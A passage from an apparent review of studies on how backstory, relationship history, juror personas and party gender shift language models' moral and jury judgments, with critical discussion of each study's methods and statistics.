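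These models moved only about half as far as people, though the comparison is rough because the sets of dilemmas differ. When Sauter and Schirmer instead spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, people moved by 8.3 points, closed models by 9.1 and open models by 11.1. Whether models react more or less strongly than people seems to depend on the kind of fact that changes, such as a bond with a relative or a record of controlling behaviour.

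Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicts whether changes to those dilemmas will affect its judgments as they affect people's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, matched people's preference on half of the unaltered dilemmas. But how much a change of relationship shifted the model's judgment on each dilemma was almost unrelated to how much it shifted people's, with a rank correlation of 0.09 (1 would mean the same order). OpenHermes 2.5, an older and much smaller model, matched people on only 35% of the unaltered dilemmas, yet its reactions to added emotional detail tracked theirs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on 20 dilemmas.

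Shen and colleagues' prompt told the models to return a rating without writing out any reasoning. Letting them reason first might not have changed the ratings much, since Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on. But their dilemmas were shorter than a quarrel with a backstory, and reasoning might help more when the history is complicated.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotional cues systematically changed models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, while human annotators showed no such pattern. The models rated acts as more acceptable when the cue was remorse and less acceptable when it was relief. If the human shift is close to zero, almost all of the models' shift is excess shift. Whether that excess is a mistake depends on the cue, since many people would defend judging someone less harshly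 for being sorry.

A model can also give a human-like rating while interpreting the character differently. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models broadly reproduced selected patterns in people's judgments of whistleblowers, but judged the disclosures to be more prosocial and less hostile than people did. Similarly, a model might rate Mel's remark a 3, as people do, but attribute it to anxiety when people see it as manipulative. An excess shift of zero would not reveal that difference.

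Relationship history can affect what a model does even when its assessment of the facts stays the same. In *RelLedger*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a small company in which a model decides whether to put a report about someone into the shared records. They fixed the event, the message and the estimated risk, and varied whether the model had a friendly or a hostile history with the people involved. Claude Sonnet 5 sent a factual notice 62 percentage points more often after a hostile history than after a friendly one. The gap was under 4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. In a related test, the type of history made no difference to how Claude, GPT and Gemini evaluated the facts.

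A grudge would not explain the rest of the results well. Claude's decision also shifted by about 19 points depending on its history with a second person who had nothing to do with the event. The gap almost vanished when the message was worded as a collaboration warning. When Huang and colleagues had the models work with stored customer records and software tools, strained histories made Claude 37.5 points *less* likely to record an event. The gaps were small for all the models when the prompt stated how bad a false alarm and a missed problem would each be. These results do not show that Claude thought worse of anyone, because reporting someone is not the same as blaming them.

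The history can also belong to the character the model plays. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) told eight small open models to act as a person with a good, neutral or bad past and then choose what to do in an unrelated situation, such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. Depending on the model, the probability of the most moral choice differed between good and bad pasts by 0.1 to 15.4 percentage points. Good pasts generally had more effect than bad ones, whereas in Shen and colleagues' experiment it was the damning histories that disrupted Llama and Gemini.

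La Cava and Tagarelli also examined whether the history affected the models' internal activity. In OLMo 2 7B, a good past raised the probability of the moral choice by only 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. But the model's internal activity still differed between good and neutral pasts. A score computed from that activity was higher for the good past in 75% of matched pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A history may therefore change a model's internal activity without changing its answers.

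## Simulated juries that hear the same evidence about different defendants

If two people stab someone in the same circumstances and for the same reasons, a jury should convict them of the same crime, regardless of their income or politics. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 language models as jurors against roughly that expectation. Wu's JuryBench contains 500 invented American criminal cases in which the evidence stays fixed and the defendant changes. The jurors also have life stories and political leanings, so the benchmark covers their backstories as well as the defendants'.

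### Two defendants for every crime

Wu had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the cases, which include about 400 possible charges. The prompt specified disputed cases, in which self-defence, duress or a mistake might clear the defendant but a conviction was slightly more likely than not. In one, a woman's partner dies of a single stab wound after a late-night argument in her apartment. Her fingerprints are on the knife. A neighbour saw them arguing but gives inconsistent descriptions, and there was no camera. Someone, apparently the victim, had been sending her threatening texts.

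The models reached a unanimous verdict in only three cases. On average, the most common verdict in a case accounted for 64.5% of the decisions.

Each case has one defendant who fits a stereotype and another who subverts it. In the prompt's examples, a poor Black woman of 37 becomes rich and educated, and a successful, grumpy white man of 49 who dismisses feminism becomes poor and empathetic. A guileless young Asian immigrant with little English becomes fluent and mischievous.

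These comparisons change several of the defendant's features at once, and some of those features may matter to the verdict, so they are not strict matched pairs, as they would be if only the defendant's gender changed. A jury deciding whether the immigrant is lying could reasonably care whether he is guileless or mischievous, and poverty can be a motive for theft.

GPT-5.4 also invented the 12 jurors, whose politics run from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). One juror, who scores +3, is a 28-year-old white law firm assistant in Chicago who has attended Black Lives Matter protests. Each of the 20 models played every juror and judged each defendant twice, once from the evidence and the defendant's background, and once with a courtroom statement of about 15 sentences added. Other researchers have audited models with real court documents. Judges write those documents after reaching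 a decision, and Wu argues that the documents leave out the uncertainty a jury faces.

### From a verdict to a number

The juror must answer "not guilty" or pick one charge from a list. A lawyer gave every charge a severity score from 0 to 15. An acquittal, including one for complete self-defence, scores 0. Charges scoring 1 to 5 are misdemeanours, which usually carry no more than a year in jail, and anything higher is a felony. The most serious crimes, punishable by death or life imprisonment, score 15.

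The *statement effect* is the severity of the verdict without the statement minus its severity with the statement, so a positive number means that the statement helped the defendant. Suppose murder scores 13, manslaughter 9 and not guilty 0. A juror who moves from murder to manslaughter after the statement contributes +4, and one who moves from not guilty to manslaughter contributes −9. The average is −2.5, although the statement helped with one juror and hurt with the other. Changes between acquittal and conviction therefore have a large effect on the averages.

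### What the statements changed

The table gives results for nine of the 20 models.

| Model | Average statement effect | Verdict milder | Verdict harsher | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.33 | 14.1% | 9.1% | 76.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.06 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 83.0% |
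| Kimi K2.5 | −0.14 | 15.9% | 16.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | −0.20 | 5.9% | 8.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Across all 20 models, between 68% and 86% of decisions stayed the same. The speech was meant to win an acquittal, but average severity rose in 15 models and fell in only five.

The averages look small because most verdicts didn't change, but those that did must have changed a lot. If Gemini 3 Flash's milder and harsher changes were equally large, each would have been about 5.7 points (0.549 ÷ (0.150 − 0.053)), more than the whole range of misdemeanours. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, slightly more verdicts became milder than harsher, yet average severity rose, so the harsher changes must have been larger on average.

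Wu did not run identical cases twice, so the study has no measure of how often verdicts change by chance. Kimi K2.5 changed about 32% of its verdicts, and they became milder almost as often as harsher. Random variation between runs would produce that pattern, but so would statements that helped some defendants and hurt others. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts became milder nearly three times as often as harsher, which random variation would not produce. The direction of a large average effect is therefore more trustworthy than the share of verdicts that changed.

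When the defendant made a statement, Wu's prompt told jurors to "especially consider the speech from the defendant". Wu removed that instruction when the defendant made no statement, so the measured effect of a statement combines the effect of the speech with the effect of telling jurors to give it special consideration.

### The comparison with human jurors

Wu compares the large share of unchanged verdicts to the claim that about 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks, but that claim is a myth. People usually attribute it to *The American Jury*, a 1966 study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, but an editor's note in Crump's *Beginning the Trial Without Becoming an Outlaw* (2026) quotes Zeisel's denial: "we never made such a discovery; we never even asked the question."

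Wu also cites Polavin's *Do Jurors Decide After Opening Statements?* (2022) for the claim that 66% to 75% of jurors kept their first opinion. Polavin reports nearly the reverse, with only 26.7% and 33.2% of jurors in two sets of mock trials keeping the same leaning from the opening statements onward. Even with the right numbers, these jurors would be hard to compare with the models, because they went on to hear a whole trial and the models heard one speech.

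The human test in Wu's appendix is more useful. Twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases, first without the statement and then with it. They kept 70% of their verdicts, made 13% milder and 17% harsher, and raised severity by 0.29 points on average. On the same cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average severity rose by almost the same amount, Qwen3's rose by 0.92 points, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell by 0.50.

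Twelve people and 25 cases make a small sample. Grok-4.3's statement effect was +0.31 on the full set but −0.31 on these 25, so the choice of cases can change even the direction of an effect. People also gave their two answers one after the other and may have wanted to look consistent, whereas the models judged the two versions in separate prompts.

### How remorse can count as an admission

In her statement, the woman in the stabbing case says that her partner came at her with a bottle, that she reacted without planning to kill him, and that she is sorry beyond words. Her account supports self-defence, but she also admits holding the knife. A juror who had doubted that the prosecution could prove this would no longer doubt it, and if the same juror found self-defence unconvincing, manslaughter would be the obvious verdict. The harsher verdict would then be a response to new evidence, and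 might well be correct.

The human participants who became harsher most often explained that they took remorse as evidence of guilt, and a few thought the speech was a performance. The lawyer rated every statement from 1 to 5 for emotional force and remorse. Among the human participants, a one-standard-deviation increase in emotional force lowered severity by about 0.17 points, and the same increase in remorse raised it by about as much.

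The models responded less uniformly to remorse. It was associated with milder verdicts from the DeepSeek V4 models, Gemini and some GPT models, but with harsher ones from Grok and a few other GPT models. It made no clear difference for about half of the 20 models. Wu found that many of the harsher jurors gave reasons such as "Though feeling regretful, he did admit". In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted on the evidence alone, then convicted after the speech, citing the defendant's admission. A Gemini 3 Flash juror instead changed from convicting to acquitting a woman accused over a concealed murder weapon, because she had explained that she feared retaliation against her family, which, unlike an apology, is a possible defence.

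These explanations are suggestive at best, because Wu had the models check each verdict against the reasons given for it and decide again if the two didn't match. The agreement between verdicts and reasons is therefore partly a result of the method.

Remorse has little bearing on which crime someone committed, which is what a JuryBench juror has to decide. It is more relevant to sentencing. Experiments reviewed in *The ‘emotional defendant effect’* (van Doorn and Kunst, 2025) suggest that a remorseful defendant can receive a lighter punishment.

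### Background fit

Wu's main finding concerns the match between juror and defendant. GPT-5.4 gave each defendant an affinity score, which estimates whether conservatives (down to −5) or liberals (up to +5) would feel closer to someone with that background. *Background fit* is the juror's ideology score multiplied by the defendant's affinity score:

background fit = juror ideology × defendant affinity.

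The Chicago juror scores +3. If the stereotyped defendant in a case has an affinity of +4 and the counterpart has an affinity of −2, this juror's fit is +12 with the stereotyped defendant and −6 with the counterpart. A conservative juror who scores −4 has a fit of −16 with the stereotyped defendant and +8 with the counterpart.

Wu then estimated how well the three factors predicted the statement effect:

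statement effect = α + β₁ × emotional force + β₂ × remorse + β₃ × background fit.

The three factors are standardised, so their coefficients can be compared. Fit had a statistically significant positive coefficient in a large majority of models and a significant negative one in none. Its effect was strongest in GPT-5.5, Grok-4.3, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Emotion and remorse helped defendants in some models and hurt them in others. Twelve jurors heard each speech, so differences in speech quality can't easily explain why well-matched jurors softened more.

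A more complicated model in the appendix adds every combination of the three factors, and the result looks much weaker. The coefficient for fit is positive in 18 of the 20 models but significant in only four. The estimates are also implausibly large. For GPT-4o Mini, they are +8.34 for fit, −7.91 for fit combined with emotion, −5.52 for fit combined with remorse and +5.29 for all three together, which add up to 0.20. The four terms overlap so heavily that the regression cannot separate their effects, so the simpler model is better evidence. Wu's suggestion that jurors discount emotional appeals from defendants they already favour rests on these unstable estimates.

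Even there, fit seems to capture shared political direction and strength of conviction more than similarity of life. A juror and a defendant who both score +1 match exactly but have a fit of only 1, while a +5 juror and a +3 defendant have a fit of 15. A juror who scores 0 has a fit of 0 with everyone, including other moderates. Wu illustrates fit with a GPT-5 Mini juror who wrote "As a mother I feel deep compassion" about a frightened mother, but motherhood affects the score only if GPT-5.4 treated it as a political cue.

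The regression also leaves out juror ideology and defendant affinity as separate factors. If the defendants lean liberal on average, liberal jurors will have a higher average fit than conservative ones, and the estimated effect of fit will include part of any general difference in how the two groups respond to speeches.

The prompt also told every juror, "Your role background may affect your decision," so a model that favoured defendants similar to the juror it was playing was arguably following instructions. Nobody checked the result against people, because nearly all the human participants placed themselves between −2 and +2 and Wu dropped fit from the analysis of the human data.

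Kerr, Hymes and colleagues (1995), in *Defendant-Juror Similarity and Mock Juror Judgments*, tested the hypothesis that jurors are more lenient toward similar defendants when the evidence is weak but harsher when it is strong, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. JuryBench contains only disputed cases, where the hypothesis predicts leniency, so it can't test whether a model playing a conservative would be harsher on a fellow conservative who was plainly guilty. Taylor and Hosch (2004) looked for both patterns in 418 felony cases from two Texas counties and reported "complex relations" between the characteristics of jurors and defendants.

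### Gaps between the paired defendants

The fit between a juror's leaning and a defendant's affinity was also associated with differences in severity before anyone had spoken. When the two matched, nearly all the models gave the stereotyped defendant a lower average severity than the counterpart, but when they were opposed, the stereotyped defendant received a higher one. Both defendants in a pair have a fit score, and Wu's explanation makes sense if the grouping was based on the stereotyped defendant's score.

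Jurors' politics mattered regardless of the defendant. Strong conservatives always gave the highest average severity, and strong liberals usually gave the lowest.

After the statements, the gap shifted in the same direction for matched and mismatched jurors in most models, and Wu concludes that each model tends either to widen the gap or to close it. But the two gaps start on opposite sides of zero, so the same shift can narrow one and widen the other. Suppose the stereotyped defendant begins 1 point below the counterpart with matched jurors and 1 point above with mismatched ones. If the statements move both gaps up by 0.5, they become −0.5 and +1.5.

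More likely, one group's speeches worked better than the other's on jurors of all kinds. GPT-5.4 wrote a separate speech for each defendant, so the difference may come from the words rather than the speaker. Having each defendant deliver both speeches, without the biographical lines, would separate the effect of the words from that of the speaker.

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the transcript of a mock sexual assault trial from an earlier human study and changed single facts about the defendant or the accusation. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for a White defendant as for a Black one, and 1.25 times as high for a dentist as for a landscaper. The human jurors had also been harsher on the White defendant, but the defendant's job had made little difference to them.

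Sun and colleagues also showed the models two versions side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. GPT-o1 chose the low-status defendant, the opposite of the pattern in the separate trials. So a model's answer to a direct comparison does not reliably show how it treats defendants one at a time.

The models' guilt ratings also varied far less than the human jurors' ratings. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation ranged from 2.7 to 11.8 for the models and from 22 to 32 for the humans. A model told only to act as a juror produces something like one juror repeated many times, which is a good reason for Wu to give the jurors different backstories.

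### One model on both sides of the courtroom

GPT-5.4 wrote the crimes, defendants, speeches and jurors, scored the politics of both sides, and was also one of the 20 models that judged the cases. Its statement effect was −0.06, so there is little sign that its own speeches had an unusually strong effect on its judgments.

The affinity scores are a bigger problem. GPT-5.4 estimated which jurors would sympathise with which defendants, and models trained on much the same kind of text then played those jurors. If all these models reproduce the same stereotype of whom conservatives pity, the scores will predict the simulated verdicts whether or not real conservatives behave that way. An expert trained in sociology reviewed the scores and corrected 51 of them, about 5% of the 1,000 defendants. The review removes odd scores, but a stereotype can seem plausible to an expert too. It would be better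 to ask liberals and conservatives how close they feel to each defendant.

The jurors are also invented. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 for realistic jury panels. The panels included a 102-year-old who was both a marine biologist and a DJ, and the main character of the sitcom *The Office*, a paper company manager from Scranton. GPT-5.4 is newer and the juror in Chicago is more believable, but Wu asked for a wide range of politics and experience rather than a panel that resembles an actual jury pool.

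The number of decisions is uncertain too. Twenty models, 12 jurors, 500 cases, two defendants and two versions of the evidence make

20 × 12 × 500 × 2 × 2 = 480,000,

but Wu reports 432,000, exactly a tenth fewer. Eighteen models would give that total, and so would 450 cases. Neither fits the results, which cover 20 models and 500 cases, and Wu does not explain the difference. Losing a random tenth of the decisions would hardly matter. If the missing decisions were concentrated in certain models or in the most sensitive cases, some of the smaller differences could change.

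### What the judge's persona does outside the courtroom

JuryBench varies the jurors mainly by politics. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, by contrast, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) built 500 judges from combinations of age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B play them.

The models judged 131 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Liu and colleagues chose only disputes in which human annotators split evenly between blaming the poster and blaming the others involved. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly blame the poster) to 5 (strongly blame the others), on which the even split puts the human average at 3.

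Ideology and personality changed the ratings most. Libertarian-left judges blamed the author least, and authoritarian-right judges most. Judges high in openness or agreeableness were more lenient, and highly conscientious ones were harsher. Age had a smaller but statistically significant effect in all four models. Gender and country had a significant effect only in GPT-4o, and social class had no significant effect in any model.

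The wording of the personas may explain some of this ranking. Class was only a label, such as "middle class", but each personality trait came with a paragraph of description that often included a moral attitude. The disagreeable judge's description included "You are a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness", while the agreeable judge's included "a moral compass". The description of high openness included "your views are liberal", which mixes personality with politics. The prompt also told the models to make their judgment reflect every aspect of their identity. The ideology result is more convincing because ideology had a strong effect even though it was also only a label.

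The models were not neutral without a persona. Their average ratings were 2.61 for Llama, 2.63 for Claude, 2.86 for GPT-4o and 3.15 for Qwen3. GPT-4o blamed the author less with no persona than with any group of personas, while Llama blamed the author more. These averages don't establish a bias against authors, though. GPT-4o had rewritten each story to about 200 words after people judged the originals. The order of the two answers also affected the ratings. When Liu and colleagues reversed it, Llama's average with personas rose from 2.71 to 3.05, which removed its apparent tendency to blame the author, while GPT-4o's fell only from 2.72 to 2.59.

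Telling the model to imagine being one of the people in the dispute had a larger effect. GPT-4o gave an average rating of 3.30 when told to imagine being the author and 1.82 when told to imagine being the opponent. Llama's averages were 3.83 and 2.28. In both models, switching roles changed the rating by about a point and a half on a five-point scale, even though the story was the same.

Liu and colleagues also had judges who disagreed argue for up to five rounds. Libertarian judges reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, and which judge spoke first made no significant difference. JuryBench's jurors vote alone, so it can't show whether a sympathetic juror would persuade the others. This may matter less than it seems, because *The American Jury* found that the first ballot almost always determines a jury's final decision, according to the editor's note in Crump.

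### Whether the personas resemble real jurors

After problems with invented panels, Harrington and Stillwell gave newer models profiles of about 1,200 real people, listing each person's sex, ethnicity, political party, income and education. These people had rated, from 0 to 10, how much a co-defendant's confession incriminated someone on trial for robbery, and the models had to give each person's rating.

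GPT-4.1's ratings were off by 2.52 points on average, Gemini 2.5's by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.36. Harrington and Stillwell compare this with 2.03, the average distance between a human rating and the human mean, and conclude that all three models did worse than ordinary human variation. That standard is too strict, because guessing the mean for everybody keeps errors small, while a realistic juror has to give a particular answer. If the ratings were bell-shaped, two people chosen at random would differ by about 2.9 points (2.03 × √2). By that measure, GPT-4.1 did somewhat better than a randomly chosen person, Gemini about the same, and Claude worse.

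Claude rated the confession 2.34 points too low on average, and the error was similar whether it played Democrats (2.20 points) or Republicans (2.38 points). In an audit that uses one model to play many jurors, the jurors may therefore seem varied but share the model's bias.

### Why an audit needs to control the judge as well

Suppose a tester has a liberal and a conservative juror judge the same two defendants, with these invented severity scores.

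| Juror | Stereotyped defendant | Counterpart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Conservative | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A tester who used only the liberal juror would conclude that the model favours the stereotyped defendant, while one who used only the conservative juror would conclude that it is prejudiced against that defendant. Averaging the two jurors' judgements would show no difference between the defendants, even though each juror treated them differently. If the liberal juror judged one defendant and the conservative juror judged the other, the tester could not tell whether the defendant or the juror had caused the gap.

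Testing with a single judge persona is enough when a product has only one. If a mediation chatbot always plays a retired schoolteacher, the test only needs to measure how that schoolteacher treats different people. When users can choose the persona, every persona should judge both defendants, and the tester should compare the two verdicts within each persona before averaging any results. The test should also include a condition with no persona, since the models' baseline verdicts differed from one another.

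The acceptable difference depends on what the model is for. A lawyer rehearsing a speech wants simulated jurors to be as partisan as real ones, but someone using a model to help decide a real complaint should want no difference in any comparison where the defendants differ only in irrelevant details.

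## How the gender and victimhood of each party change the verdict

The paired defendants in JuryBench differ in wealth, education and temperament at once. Gender is easier to isolate because a tester can often change it by replacing "boyfriend" with "girlfriend" and correcting the pronouns. A character's gender is about the smallest backstory possible, and it adds no fact about what anyone did.

In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum whose users vote on who was at fault in a quarrel. Each post has a narrator, who is judged, and exactly one counterpart. In one post, a 28-year-old man complains that his boyfriend drops used contact lenses around their home. He has started picking up the dried lenses and dropping them on his boyfriend, who calls this immature.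 GPT-4o rewrote the posts to cover all four combinations of narrator and counterpart gender.

This allows two comparisons. Changing only the narrator from a man to a woman shows whether a model is more lenient toward a woman it is judging, and changing only the partner shows whether it thinks the same act is worse when it affects a woman. An audit that made only the first comparison would miss most of what Sharma and colleagues found.

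### The person affected matters more

Four models judged every version. When one person's gender changed, between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts flipped, and 64% to 73% of those flips favoured women. A flip favours women if a female narrator is not blamed when a male narrator is, or if the narrator is blamed only when the other person is a woman.

The *net shift* is the number of flips in one direction minus the number in the other, divided by all the pairs compared. For GPT-5 mini it is

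(3,502 − 1,326) / 45,065 = 4.8%.

In the table, a positive net shift favours women. The last two columns give the factor that multiplies the odds of blame when that person is changed to a woman.

| Model | Flip rate | Net shift, narrator changed | Net shift, counterpart changed | Odds, female narrator | Odds, female counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | +1.6% | +8.1% | 0.65 | 9.2 |
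| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | +1.0% | +3.8% | 0.48 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | +1.1% | +9.4% | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | +0.9% | +2.6% | 0.74 | 3.5 |

A female narrator had 9% to 52% lower odds of blame, while a female counterpart multiplied the narrator's odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2. The counterpart's gender had the larger effect in all four models, even though nobody had asked them to judge her.

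In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree will justify the rent and debt. The partner enrols anyway and then quits. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. One of the three, GPT-5 mini, found both at fault and called her "childish/unproductive". Under the prompt, "everyone's at fault" counted as blame for the narrator, so a verdict can shift in a woman's favour on this measure without clearing her.

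The rewrites are close to matched pairs, with some exceptions. When a male narrator with a pregnant wife became a woman, for instance, GPT-4o had to make the narrator pregnant instead, which moved a complaint about exhaustion from one character to the other. In an audit of 50 rewrites, the counterpart's gender was correct in all of them and the narrator's in 92%. Those errors would slightly shrink the measured effect of the narrator's gender, but not nearly enough to explain the difference between the two effects.

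### How a ninefold rise in odds can be a small shift

GPT-5 mini blamed male narrators in 14% of posts when the counterpart was a man and in 23% when the counterpart was a woman. The odds of blame, meaning the chance that the model blames the narrator divided by the chance that it doesn't, were 0.16 (0.14 / 0.86) with a male counterpart and 0.30 (0.23 / 0.77) with a female one, or 1.8 times as high.

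The figure of 9.2 measures the change within a single post. Sharma and colleagues used a regression that gives each post its own starting tendency toward blame, and most posts start a long way from the borderline. Suppose that a model judges 100 posts and that a female counterpart multiplies the odds of blame by 9.2 in every one:

- In 76 posts the narrator is plainly innocent, and the chance of blame rises from 0.1% to 0.9%.
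- In 20 posts the case is borderline, and the chance rises from 50% to 90%.
- In 4 posts the narrator is plainly guilty, and the chance rises from 99% to 99.9%.

The expected number of narrators blamed rises from 14 to 23, as it did for GPT-5 mini. The model's overall net shift is even smaller, at 4.8%, because it averages the large effect of the counterpart's gender with the small effect of the narrator's.

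The 9.2 figure for GPT-5 mini also depends on the posts' starting tendencies following a bell curve. A simpler estimate for matched pairs divides the number of flips toward blame by the number away from it. This gives 2,263 / 447, or 5.1, for GPT-5 mini, and the published counts give 4.4 for Llama, 2.7 for Qwen and 2.4 for DeepSeek. Both methods show a rise in blame, but for GPT-5 mini "fivefold" is probably a safer description than "ninefold". The net shift is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many users would get a different answer.

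### Chance flips and mistaken verdicts

Sharma and colleagues also ran 150 posts five times in each version. Between 90% and 93% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched its majority verdict for the same text. This implies two runs of an identical post would disagree roughly 10% to 20% of the time, so chance could account for most or all of the model's 10.7% flip rate. For Llama, the same calculation gives a disagreement rate of 1.5% to 4%, below its flip rate of 5.2%.

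Chance can't explain the direction of the flips, though, because 73% of GPT-5 mini's flips favoured women. For each comparison, Sharma and colleagues used McNemar's test, which checks for this kind of imbalance.

A flip also doesn't show which of the two verdicts was wrong. Redditors had blamed the narrator in about 20% of the original posts, but Llama did so in only 8% of its verdicts. Among the posts where Llama blamed the narrator only if the counterpart was a woman, Redditors had blamed the narrator in 44%. In that 44%, the harsher verdict matched the Redditors', and Llama had been too lenient when the counterpart was a man.

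The four versions also cannot show whether models add blame for upsetting a woman or remove it for upsetting a man, because every counterpart is a man or a woman. In an earlier test of relationship conflicts, *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) signalled gender through first names and included gender-neutral ones, which gave nine pairings. Names can also suggest age or class, but a gender-neutral version would provide a baseline.

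### Sympathy, harm and protection

Sharma and colleagues had the models rate the counterpart from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, using 15% of the posts, to find out what else changed with the counterpart's gender. A female counterpart received 0.42 to 0.50 points more sympathy than a male one. The models also rated her as having suffered more harm (by 0.29 to 0.47 points) and needing more protection (by 0.31 to 0.52). They rated her as more reasonable, less responsible for the conflict and less in control of it.

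The narrator's gender affected GPT-5 mini's sympathy for the counterpart in many posts where it didn't change the verdict. When the narrator was a man, that sympathy rose by 0.41 points in posts where the model excused him both times, and by 0.69 points where it went from excusing to blaming him.

Protectiveness seems to be only part of the explanation. Increases in sympathy, perceived harm and reasonableness each predicted a flip toward blame in three of the four models, while an increase in the need for protection did so in two. The result for reasonableness is the most troubling because rating a woman's conduct as more justified than a man's identical conduct holds the two to different standards, which feeling sorrier for her need not do. These are correlations between answers, like the link between sympathy and leniency in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and they don't establish that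 one judgment caused the other.

### Couples, families and housework

Changing one person's gender in a romantic post also turns a straight couple into a gay one, or the reverse, and models may judge those couples differently. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were explicitly not about romantic partners. A female counterpart still multiplied the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2 across all four models. Llama's figure fell from 8.1 to 4.2, so romantic posts account for much, but not all, of the headline result.

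In every model, the counterpart's gender had a stronger effect in conflicts about communication and relationships and a weaker effect in family conflicts. For GPT-5 mini, the effect was 4.6 percentage points smaller in family conflicts and 5.1 points larger in conflicts about housework. The effect of the narrator's gender hardly varied by topic.

Changing the judge's persona made little difference to the pattern. The models judged 766 posts while playing a person, a man or a woman from each of 19 countries. A female counterpart raised blame in all 57 combinations in three of the models, while DeepSeek produced too few flips to analyse by country. The effect was not clearly related to gender equality in each country.

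### Where other studies agree

For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a narrator who has clearly behaved badly asks for advice. In one, the narrator runs an urban apiary with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Ten models gave free-form answers, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, also scored all the answers for features such as punitive wording, empathy and putting full blame on the narrator.

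In scenarios about couples, the answers put full blame on male narrators 23 percentage points more often than on female ones. In public conflicts, such as a dispute with a colleague, the gap was 6 points. Si and colleagues suggest that public conflicts give a model less relationship context to base an excuse on.

Their design is another possible explanation. In the couples, both genders changed at once, so a man wronging his girlfriend became a woman wronging her boyfriend. In the public conflicts, only the narrator's gender changed. In the Reddit results, GPT-5 mini blamed 23% of men in conflict with a woman and 13% of women in conflict with a man, a gap of 10 points, but changing only the narrator's gender moved its blame rate by just 1 or 2 points. Much of the 23-point gap may therefore come from the gender of the person wronged. The comparison can't settle whether it does, because the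 couples and the public scenarios also differ in subject.

Models favour women even when there is no other person to protect. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) reworded 550 one-sentence claims, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", with different pronouns and labels. All nine models judged women's claims fair more often than men's, by 2.4 to 14 percentage points. Most judged non-binary people's claims fair even more often.

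These gaps are mostly larger than the 1- or 2-point effect of a narrator's gender on Reddit. The wording may be one reason, because a label such as "as a man" stands out in a single sentence but is easier to miss in a typical Reddit post, which has about 350 words of other material. The question was also different, since a model can judge a claim to a raise unfair without judging that the person who makes it has done anything wrong.

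### Where the results conflict

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, emphasise how much models differ, whereas the other studies found a consistent direction in every model. They asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse, or to torture, a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models answered each version 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

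Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rating was 7.00 for a man and 1.48 for a woman, while Claude Fable 5's averages were 5.06 and 4.79. Three models gave the same rating for both: Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. Mistral Small 4 rated torture as significantly less acceptable when the victim was a woman, but its ratings for abuse did not differ significantly.

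The models differed in whether they showed a gap and how large it was, but none significantly favoured men. The opposite directions that Bolzoni and Capraro report come from a separate task, in which models guessed whether a boy or a girl had written a phrase, such as one about a favourite toy. That task measures stereotypes about who writes what, so it has little bearing on blame.

The question format probably explains some of the variety. Asking one question 50 times shows how steady a model's answer is, but little about how the model would treat other cases. Models that always pick an end of the scale also have no room to show a preference. Across thousands of varied Reddit posts, even DeepSeek's distilled model, which excused narrators 96% of the time, showed a small bias.

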